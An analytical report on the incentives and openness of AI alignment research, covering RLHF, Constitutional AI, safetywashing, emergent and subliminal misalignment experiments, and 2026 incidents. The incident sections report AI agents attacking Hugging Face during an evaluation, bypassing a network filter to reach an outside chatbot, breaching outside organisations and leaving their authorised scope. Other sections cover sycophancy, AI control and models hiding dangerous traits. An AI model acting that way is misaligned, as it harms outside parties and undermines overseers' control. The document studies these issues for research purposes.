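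Some of the latest fall comes from the index's new, stricter indicators, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. But while Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, IBM rose to 95, the highest score in any edition, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the index team approached agreed to prepare a report on their own practices, compared with only 30% of the 23 contacted for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This drop in participation is better evidence of growing reticence than the scores, because stricter indicators do not lower participation directly, although they may have made the report more work to prepare.

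The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on the index, on average, than the eight with closed models, but Alibaba and DeepSeek scored only 26 and 32 although anyone can download their models. Training data, which some alignment questions depend on, remained among the worst-documented subjects. Google and OpenAI scored zero on basic facts about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Those facts would help a competitor more than someone looking for hidden goals in the model.

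Most of the index's indicators concern neither research findings nor alignment, so it gives less support to the idea that companies are open about safety and closed about everything else. Anthropic generally keeps capability research private, but it ranked second in 2025 among the six companies the index has scored every year. A company can evidently withhold its methods and still disclose a good deal about its models and policies.

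### Open capability research and secret alignment research

DeepSeek publishes a lot about its methods despite its low score. Its technical reports cover the design of its models and the reinforcement learning behind R1. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) goes further with its fully open Olmo models. Both organisations have more to gain from openness than a market leader does. Ai2 is a non-profit that exists partly to make AI research open, and DeepSeek is still catching up, so it gives up less of an advantage by publishing.

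In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that its new alignment research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would release results only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because of a particular safety benefit. Nate Soares, then executive director, said that a better basic understanding of intelligent systems might also reveal ways to build more capable ones. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share. In 2020 MIRI reported that this line of research had progressed too slowly and that it was moving away from it. Secrecy may not have caused the slow progress, but it prevented outsiders from finding errors or continuing the unfinished work.

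Companies keep some protective work private too. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that published research on AI security describes many attacks and few defences. Academics can publish an attack on a company's model, while the company has little reason to explain how it stopped the attack. Delaney and colleagues point out that describing a safeguard can also help people defeat it. Withholding such details may therefore be safer, but outside researchers may then spend time inventing defences that companies already use.

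Other omissions are harder to justify on safety grounds. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats a Financial Times report in which current and former researchers claimed that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Companies can also publish safety documents late. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google published a six-page summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after first releasing the model to the public. The lawmakers complained that the summary contained no substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part. Google DeepMind said it stood by its approach.

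### Caution, competition and reputation

A company might withhold capability findings to prevent misuse or to keep a competitive advantage, and it might publish safety findings to reduce everyone's risk or to look responsible. Its publication record would look much the same whichever motives it had, so the useful evidence comes from cases where those motives would lead to different decisions.

MIRI's policy of secrecy is the clearest case of caution, because the institute had no product and would have lost nothing to competitors by publishing. Anthropic's early conduct is also consistent with caution. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, which gave rivals time to release their own assistants. Anthropic has since become a large commercial developer, and its rule against publishing capability research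 now also protects its revenue. It is therefore no longer possible to tell from the rule alone whether caution or commercial interest is the stronger motive.

DeepMind's six-month embargo is easier to explain by competition than by caution. The delay gives the company a valuable head start, but a method that is dangerous in the wrong hands is usually still dangerous six months later. Hassabis blamed commercial pressure. And if caution were the main motive, DeepMind would have no reason to suppress an unflattering comparison between Gemini and a rival, since nobody would learn from it how to build a better model.

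That kind of suppression suggests that concern for reputation influences what companies publish. So does the fact that publishing alignment research can bring a company credit without giving away its best methods. Delaney and colleagues expect a good safety record to attract staff and customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very poor score but have little reason to aim for the top one. If this is right, publicity can push companies to a tolerable level of disclosure but not much beyond it.

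Recruitment also gives companies a reason to publish capability research. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) draws on interviews with three current and two former DeepMind employees. Some researchers think the focus on Gemini has displaced the open-ended science that once attracted academics. But interviewees also gave other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers and shares in competitors that are not yet public. A company's reputation among researchers evidently matters, though perhaps less than it did when rivals could not offer so much money.

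Regulators can make some disclosure compulsory. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents. Supporting these laws may earn OpenAI goodwill, and the laws would also oblige its competitors to report. If the laws made companies reveal more about risks but left training methods secret, they would widen the gap between the two kinds of disclosure.

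The largest companies seem to withhold capabilities research today mainly because of competition, and secondarily out of caution, which varies between them. Reputation better explains which safety findings they choose to publish. The motive matters less than the result for relative speed, because hiding a training method slows rivals just as much whether the company does it for profit or out of caution. The motive does affect how long the secrecy will last, since a company protecting its profits will publish once the method has lost its commercial value.

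Albergotti reports that people at leading laboratories commonly say staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Hassabis, by contrast, believes the retreat from open research is one of the things holding AI back, which he thinks may not be bad. If he is right, selective openness helps alignment research relative to capability research, because alignment findings remain available while capability findings spread more slowly. If the staff are right, secrecy mostly affects universities and smaller developers. Alignment research would then gain little, because the leading companies would still learn from one another by hiring and would advance capabilities about as fast as before.

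## Case histories: when alignment work pays and when it does not

Three case histories help explain why companies pay for alignment research, which is hard to learn from publication records. The cases are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Constitutional AI, and some interpretability findings that outside researchers used to design a faster language model. In each case, research that began as alignment work turned out to be commercially useful, though the company that paid for it did not always get the benefit.

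### From preferences to a product

A language model first learns to predict the next token in web text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with more story prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this reply next to one from the researchers' own model, InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

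Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns those preferences into a training signal. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI's alignment team, applied it to GPT-3 with help from about 40 contractors.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
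2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. It treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

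P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices more probable. Each ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons for training the reward model.

In the third step, the model tries to maximise the average of

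r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability after the first step. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from the first-step model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can learn strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

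Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. But it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic language, because the training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

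The final reinforcement-learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, who were on OpenAI's alignment team, made a commercial case for alignment research. They concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

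They also considered the "alignment tax", any loss of capability that alignment causes. A high tax would give people a reason to keep using the unaligned model. Their first version did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, but mixing some of the original training text into the third step recovered most of the loss.

Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's API. More than half were requests for writing or brainstorming, and under a fifth were classification or question answering, which make up much of the public training data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks, and contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to both of the resulting models. Outsiders could have copied the algorithm from the paper but would have struggled to get the prompts. This kind of alignment research therefore benefits from private data, as Millidge says capability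 research does.

OpenAI soon used the method in its products, including ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

### The dispute over RLHF

Some alignment researchers thought that RLHF had mainly helped companies sell AI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had wanted to study harder problems, such as how people could supervise a system whose answers they cannot judge unaided. Like RLHF, the proposed solutions require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that impractical, so he set out to show that the basic version worked. He argued that by building RLHF, researchers can learn more about where it fails than they would by speculating, and also gain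 practical skill.

Christiano's critics mainly objected that RLHF makes AI more useful and so attracts money that speeds up capability research. He replied that RLHF was not yet very important to company profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF eventually. He also thought that holding it back would lead people to underestimate what models could do, which would cause a more sudden change later. His wild guess was that his involvement in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

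In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and a critic made a rare attempt to put numbers on such a disagreement. The critic attributed about $10 billion of extra AI investment to ChatGPT and most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy for many people to try, when few had noticed how good language models already were. The critic compared the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%, which he thought might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go towards general AI, and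 he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

They also looked for a test of RLHF's commercial value. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that threatened some users. The critic called it "economically unviable" and took it as evidence that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. The comparison would be useful if Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation alone, but the critic relied on another commenter's guess that it had. Comparing two versions of GPT-3.5, one of which OpenAI had trained with a reward model, is also inconclusive because OpenAI may have changed the training data as well.

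The earlier test for relative speed puts these guesses in perspective. Suppose advanced AI was ten years away. Losing four weeks would shorten the time left for alignment research by about 0.8%. Losing ten weeks (two weeks multiplied by the critic's factor of five) would shorten it by about 2%. In that case, RLHF would have helped on balance if it made alignment research more than 2% more productive over the decade. That seems plausible, because so much later alignment research builds on RLHF. But the calculation leaves out the critic's worry about a worse race, which could outweigh everything else, and it treats all research that uses RLHF as progress on alignment.

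The critic and Christiano agreed that RLHF had some commercial value, and Christiano had always expected someone to develop it. If he was right, researchers who wanted to reduce risk mainly affected when companies got the method and how they used it. Charitable funding adds the least to alignment research that a company would soon have paid for anyway.

### Replacing human labels

Contractors' judgements are slow to collect and become unreliable when a task is too difficult for the contractor. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces many of those judgements with a model's own. People write a list of principles, the "constitution". The model then answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises its answers in light of a principle and rewrites them. Researchers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of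 answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train the reward model in place of contractors' judgements about harm, though Anthropic still used human judgements about helpfulness.

Suppose a contractor earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each comparison. A million comparisons would then cost $1 million. If a model reads 2,000 tokens for each comparison at $1 per million tokens, a million comparisons would cost $2,000. Real savings would be smaller, because people have to write the principles and check the results.

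Constitutional AI also bears on a long-term alignment problem, since people will need help from AI to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Delaney and colleagues, who counted companies' papers and analysed their incentives, put it in the same category as two more speculative approaches to that problem, debate and iterated amplification. In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, developers train a new model to imitate a person working with many copies of an older one. Constitutional AI already makes chatbots less likely to offend customers or break rules on hate speech. Debate and amplification offered no such benefit in 2024, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the methods that were ready to use.

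AI feedback can also serve capability research, as in DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to grade answers. A good enough grader can judge a proof or a program as easily as it can judge politeness.

### Interpretability and the Hyena architecture

The third case began with research that did not obviously lead to a product. In 2021 and 2022, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the word "Ms" appears again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely.

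The finding was useful to people who wanted to replace the transformer. A standard transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Many designs that needed less computation had turned out worse at language. The work on induction heads gave researchers a way to check a new design. They can train a tiny version on made-up sequences, at almost no cost, and see whether it learns to look up and copy earlier items. If it can't, a large version will probably disappoint.

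Michael Poli and colleagues used tests of this kind when they designed Hyena, an architecture published in 2023, and wrote that "evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" had informed the design. Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Its main operation ran about 100 times as fast as the transformer's on texts of about 64,000 tokens.

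This is a clear case of interpretability helping to improve capabilities, as d0themath predicted. The effect was modest, because Poli's team took tests and some guidance from the findings but drew on other work for the design itself, and the transformer remained the standard. The benefit also went to people outside Anthropic, since Poli's team was largely academic and Anthropic earned nothing from Hyena. Delaney and colleagues cite Hyena as an example of better understanding leading to more useful AI, but they describe the economic benefit to companies as indirect.

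Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic nevertheless wrote well over half of the interpretability papers in their data. They suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do, and add that impressive interpretability work helps with recruitment. A company's founders can therefore keep a field going for years before it makes money, though other companies have less reason to do the same.

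### Which alignment work has buyers

RLHF and Constitutional AI fixed faults that a customer would notice within minutes, such as an ignored instruction or an insulting reply. This suggests that companies will fund alignment work that removes such faults, but have weaker reasons to study failures that are rare, distant or embarrassing to discover. The economic argument about externalities predicts roughly this, because companies lose sales over faults that customers notice.

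The table gives some of the main reasons that Delaney and colleagues identified for and against company spending on each area.

| Research area | Why a company might fund it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | More helpful answers, fewer offensive ones | The more speculative methods pay off slowly |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | Opens up uses such as surgery and driving | Can lower peak performance |
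| Safety evaluations | Helps to satisfy regulators and customers | A failed test can damage the company |
| Reducing power-seeking | Lowers liability for serious accidents | May make agents worse at pursuing goals |
| Model organisms (models with a deliberate dangerous trait) | Little commercial benefit | May alarm the public and invite regulation |
| Safety between several AI systems | Useful once agents deal with one another | Hard to say whose system caused a failure |
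| Control of possibly misaligned models | May allow a company to use a model it can't fully trust | Suggests that the company distrusts its own models |

Research on model organisms shows how embarrassing findings can affect a company's incentives. If a company's researchers demonstrate that a model can hide a dangerous trait, a court may later find it easier to call the company negligent. The company can therefore save money by knowing less about its models, at least until something goes wrong.

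Safety evaluations are a partial exception to the rule. Companies have good reasons to fund them, but may want something different from what the public needs, because a company benefits most from a test that looks demanding and is easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and charities should support evaluations however much companies spend on them.

The analysis rests on judgement, without budget data, and deliberately leaves out the values of staff and founders, but its forecasts can be partly checked. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control but expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a "Loss of Control" team at Google DeepMind that works on control and alignment evaluations, so the forecast was right for at least one company, although the team's size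 is unknown from this evidence. The review also lists a team for amplified oversight, which belongs to the slower end of human-feedback research. This suggests that the preference for quick results has exceptions.

### Safety tests that improve with capability

If customers reward only some kinds of safety, a company may also present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety benchmarks would allow this. The lead authors worked at the Center for AI Safety.

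They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so they treated it as a single capability score. They compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that test.

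| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which model's answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
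| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several safety tests correlated with the capability score more strongly than that, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

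The two negative results matter most for incentives. More capable models were worse at resisting sycophancy, so the problem would not go away as companies improved their products. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so customers may not complain about sycophancy, and training on people's preferences could even reward it. The rule about noticeable faults therefore applies only to faults that also annoy the customer.

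Alignment research on a subject can be worthwhile even when the correlation is high. Contractors rated InstructGPT above a model more than 100 times its size, so RLHF plainly did something that scale had not. Ren and colleagues compared chat models that had all had some kind of instruction training, so their comparison hides the effect of that training. Similarly, they say the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, is useful for comparing methods on one model but mostly tracks accuracy across different models.

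The sample also included only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 30% and 80%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

A 2026 test is consistent with the negative results. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to attempt one, so the figures don't show how much more often Astra tried.

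### The pauses of 2026

These studies describe an industry that mainly sold chatbots. By 2026, companies were also selling agents that act on other people's systems, where a misaligned model can do obvious damage.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

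A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Then Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

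Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models. It used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a new version that took effect on 24 February removed the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

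#### Misalignment as a cost

On one reading, these events mean that misalignment now costs companies money. An agent that may act outside its task is a worse product, because businesses will hesitate to give it their passwords. A delayed release postpones income, and a pause leaves expensive equipment idle.

If half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 goes to R&D, as in 2025, the company will spend roughly $480 million a week on R&D computing. Idling all of that capacity for two weeks would waste nearly $1 billion, more than five times the $180 million payroll estimated earlier for the entire technical safety field. The August pause must have cost much less, because it covered only some of the training and OpenAI could use the chips for other work. Even a tenth of the $1 billion would justify a good deal of research into preventing the next pause.

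The shelved release is the best evidence for this reading. OpenAI acted on an internal test, before any customer had complained. It was also under competitive pressure, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than a week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. If competition alone determined releases, OpenAI would have released the model anyway.

#### Competition as the deciding factor

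The other reading is that companies are cautious only as far as their rivals allow. Anthropic's new policy resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as careful as it can be while staying ahead. The old promise would have applied wherever Anthropic stood in the race, but the company's restraint now depends on other companies' progress.

OpenAI's conduct in August and early September also fits this reading. It resumed its largest run and began to roll out a new model within a week, and another serious incident followed on 20 September. There is no public sign that customers left. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, published by Axios in September, gives a figure well above the roughly $40 billion that The Business Times reported in August. The newer figure comes from unnamed sources and may not be comparable with the older one, but it doesn't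 support the idea that misalignment had already reduced sales. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

Anthropic's behaviour after it dropped the promise complicates both readings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A company can evidently stop some of its work without a general promise to pause. But both companies paused only after their models had caused trouble outside the company, and a promise to pause when safeguards are missing would have required them to act sooner.

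#### What the new incentive covers

The incentives have probably changed for one kind of alignment work, keeping agents within their instructions. The harm at Hugging Face fell on an outsider, and economists would normally expect a company to neglect that kind of harm. But all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to work out whose system was responsible. Delaney and colleagues had named unclear blame as a reason for companies to neglect failures that involve several AI systems, but that reason doesn't apply when one developer runs them all.

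Greater use of agents also makes some rare failures common. If an agent leaves its permitted scope once in 100,000 tasks, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day will see this about every ten days. If the company runs a million tasks a day, it will see about ten such failures daily. It then has a commercial reason to study a failure it could once have ignored.

Companies have less financial incentive to find a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to succeed at something its developers would forbid. Such a model would pass routine tests and cause no incident, so it wouldn't delay a release or lose customers. Finding it early might even cost the company money by delaying a product that seemed ready. Much of the alignment research that Millidge had in mind concerns this kind of hidden fault, and the events of 2026 give companies less reason to pay for it than for better monitoring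 and containment.

Outsiders may not benefit much from the alignment work that companies pay for. Records of what agents did during an incident are as private as the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, and companies already keep some safeguards secret. If companies share neither the records nor the safeguards, they may get better at controlling their own agents while outside researchers learn little about why the agents misbehaved.

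## Experiments compared by access: what alignment researchers can do with open and closed models

What outsiders can learn about a misbehaving model depends on how much access they have to it. Millidge wrote in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) that "almost nothing can be done to align a model" through an API that only takes inputs and returns outputs. Researchers have since run alignment experiments at every level of access, from text alone to everything a company's own staff can use, so his claim can now be checked.

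### Text through an API

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with the misalignment evaluations each had built for its own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic put OpenAI's models into simulated situations and looked for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse. Anthropic also tested how well the models could undermine safety evaluations and oversight. OpenAI (2025) published the results of its tests on Anthropic's models the same day.

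Tests like these need only text, because a model's replies can show that it flatters users or helps with a crime. A second company's tests are useful because each developer may have its own blind spots, as Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). But Anthropic ran its tests with some external safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange. A customer who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. The results also dated quickly, because by the time OpenAI published its half, it had released GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on sycophancy and hallucination.

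Some measurements are impossible with text alone. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of filters for harmful content, which estimate the probability that a message is harmful and flag it if that probability is above a threshold. To compare two filters fairly, researchers vary the threshold and record how many harmful messages each filter catches and how many of its alarms are false. If the API returns only the final verdict, they see each filter at a single threshold and can't tell whether the one that misses more is worse or just has a higher threshold. A company could solve this by returning the probabilities, without publishing any weights. It is harder to make a study repeatable after the owner has changed or withdrawn the model.

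### Fine-tuning through an API

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this "emergent misalignment" in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write code with security holes. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on two closed models, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and on two open-weight models from Alibaba. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, as a control. They then asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

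| Model | Access | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuning API | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning API | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 | Open-weight | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open-weight | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

The largest effect appeared in GPT-4o, whose weights are not available to outsiders, but Costa and Vicente could still examine the damage in some detail through the API. They asked each version of the model to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 in each role. Ten repetitions produced 30,000 answers per version. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure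 code, so part of the change came from fine-tuning of any kind.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests defences against emergent misalignment on GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models. This is alignment work in Millidge's sense, since its goal is to change how a model behaves. The GPT-4.1 experiments used only OpenAI's public service.

However, the service hides a lot from users. They can multiply the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, but OpenAI chooses the default. The comparison in the table is therefore not quite fair, and GPT-4.1 may have fallen further than Qwen3 because of how OpenAI trains it. According to the defences paper, GPT-4.1 is the largest frontier model that OpenAI lets the public fine-tune. The version in the paper dates from April 2025 and was 14 months old when the paper appeared. Astral Codex Ten puts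 open models about six months behind the leading laboratories, so someone who wants to modify a recent model may do better with downloaded weights.

### Weights and activations

A second strange effect of fine-tuning shows why the hidden settings matter. In "subliminal learning", researchers tell one model (the teacher) that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a second copy of the model (the student) on the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, its answer is sometimes cats. The effect worries alignment researchers because a filter on the training data would find nothing wrong.

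Earlier researchers had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. Because OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, turned to open-weight models, where they could control every setting. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + c · BA

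Here c is a scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices whose shared dimension, r, is called the rank. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain only 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000.

Nief and colleagues used LoRA to train student models at several ranks, with 10,000 lists for each. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the share was 1% at rank 2, about 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on Qwen's standard instructions, which begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. Removing those instructions from the test at rank 32 cut the share from 50% to about 13%.

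Because they had the model's weights, Nief and colleagues could switch the LoRA addition on and off for individual words. For cats and eagles, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the subliminal learning effect, while switching it on everywhere except at that word produced very little. API users could not run this test. The result is reassuring because it suggests that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass traits between models dependably.

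It is unclear whether that reassurance applies to OpenAI's models. Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's service as training all the weights. If they are right, the LoRA explanation can't account for subliminal learning in GPT-4.1, though it might if OpenAI uses LoRA. Outsiders can't check which method OpenAI uses, but OpenAI could easily settle the question by disclosing it.

Costa and Vicente also needed weights to look for a cause. They suspected that insecure code damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, so they gave three versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 character descriptions and recorded the activations after each of its 94 layers. They then measured how many independent directions the activations varied in, using

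PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. Two directions with equal variation give a PR of 2. If three quarters of the variation lies along one of them, PR falls to 1.6. In the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that went beyond what secure code had done. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two kinds of code was only half a point, and each version came from a single training run. This is modest support for their explanation, and they could not look for it in GPT-4.1, where the misalignment was worst.

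### Weights with training data and checkpoints

With a model's weights, researchers can locate a behaviour inside the model, but they usually need the training data to find out where it came from. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Allen Institute's fully open series. The institute had fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. The answers came from 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them.

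Xiao and Aranguri compared the checkpoints from before and after this stage. They sorted changes in the model's behaviour into groups and matched each group with the training pairs most like it, without deciding in advance what to look for. Most of the changes they found were harmless, such as starting to put titles in bold. But the later checkpoint was also more likely to answer harmful requests when the user added an innocent instruction, such as a word limit. Standard safety tests would probably miss this, because they use harmful requests without such additions. On 120 requests with an added instruction, the later checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful reply 7.63% of the time, while the earlier one almost never did.

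To find the responsible pairs, they represented the change in behaviour as a vector v, the model's average activations for a harmful reply minus those for a harmless one. For each training pair d, they calculated a similar vector, v_d, from the better-marked answer minus the other. They then ranked the pairs by

score(d) = (v · v_d) / (|v| |v_d|)

A score of 1 means the pair pushes the model in exactly the direction of the bad behaviour, and −1 means it pushes the opposite way. Many of the top pairs contained a harmful request and had the wrong answer marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri either removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs or swapped their marks, then repeated the whole training stage. They did the same with three other rankings.

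| How they ranked the pairs | Cost of ranking | Harmful replies after removing 30,000 | Harmful replies after swapping 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By each pair's estimated effect on the weights | $320 | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By a language model's rating of how toxic the answers are | $500 | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| By activations | $30 | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the pairs did not lower the model's scores in mathematics or instruction-following. Swapping the marks reduced the fault more but lowered the model's mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%.

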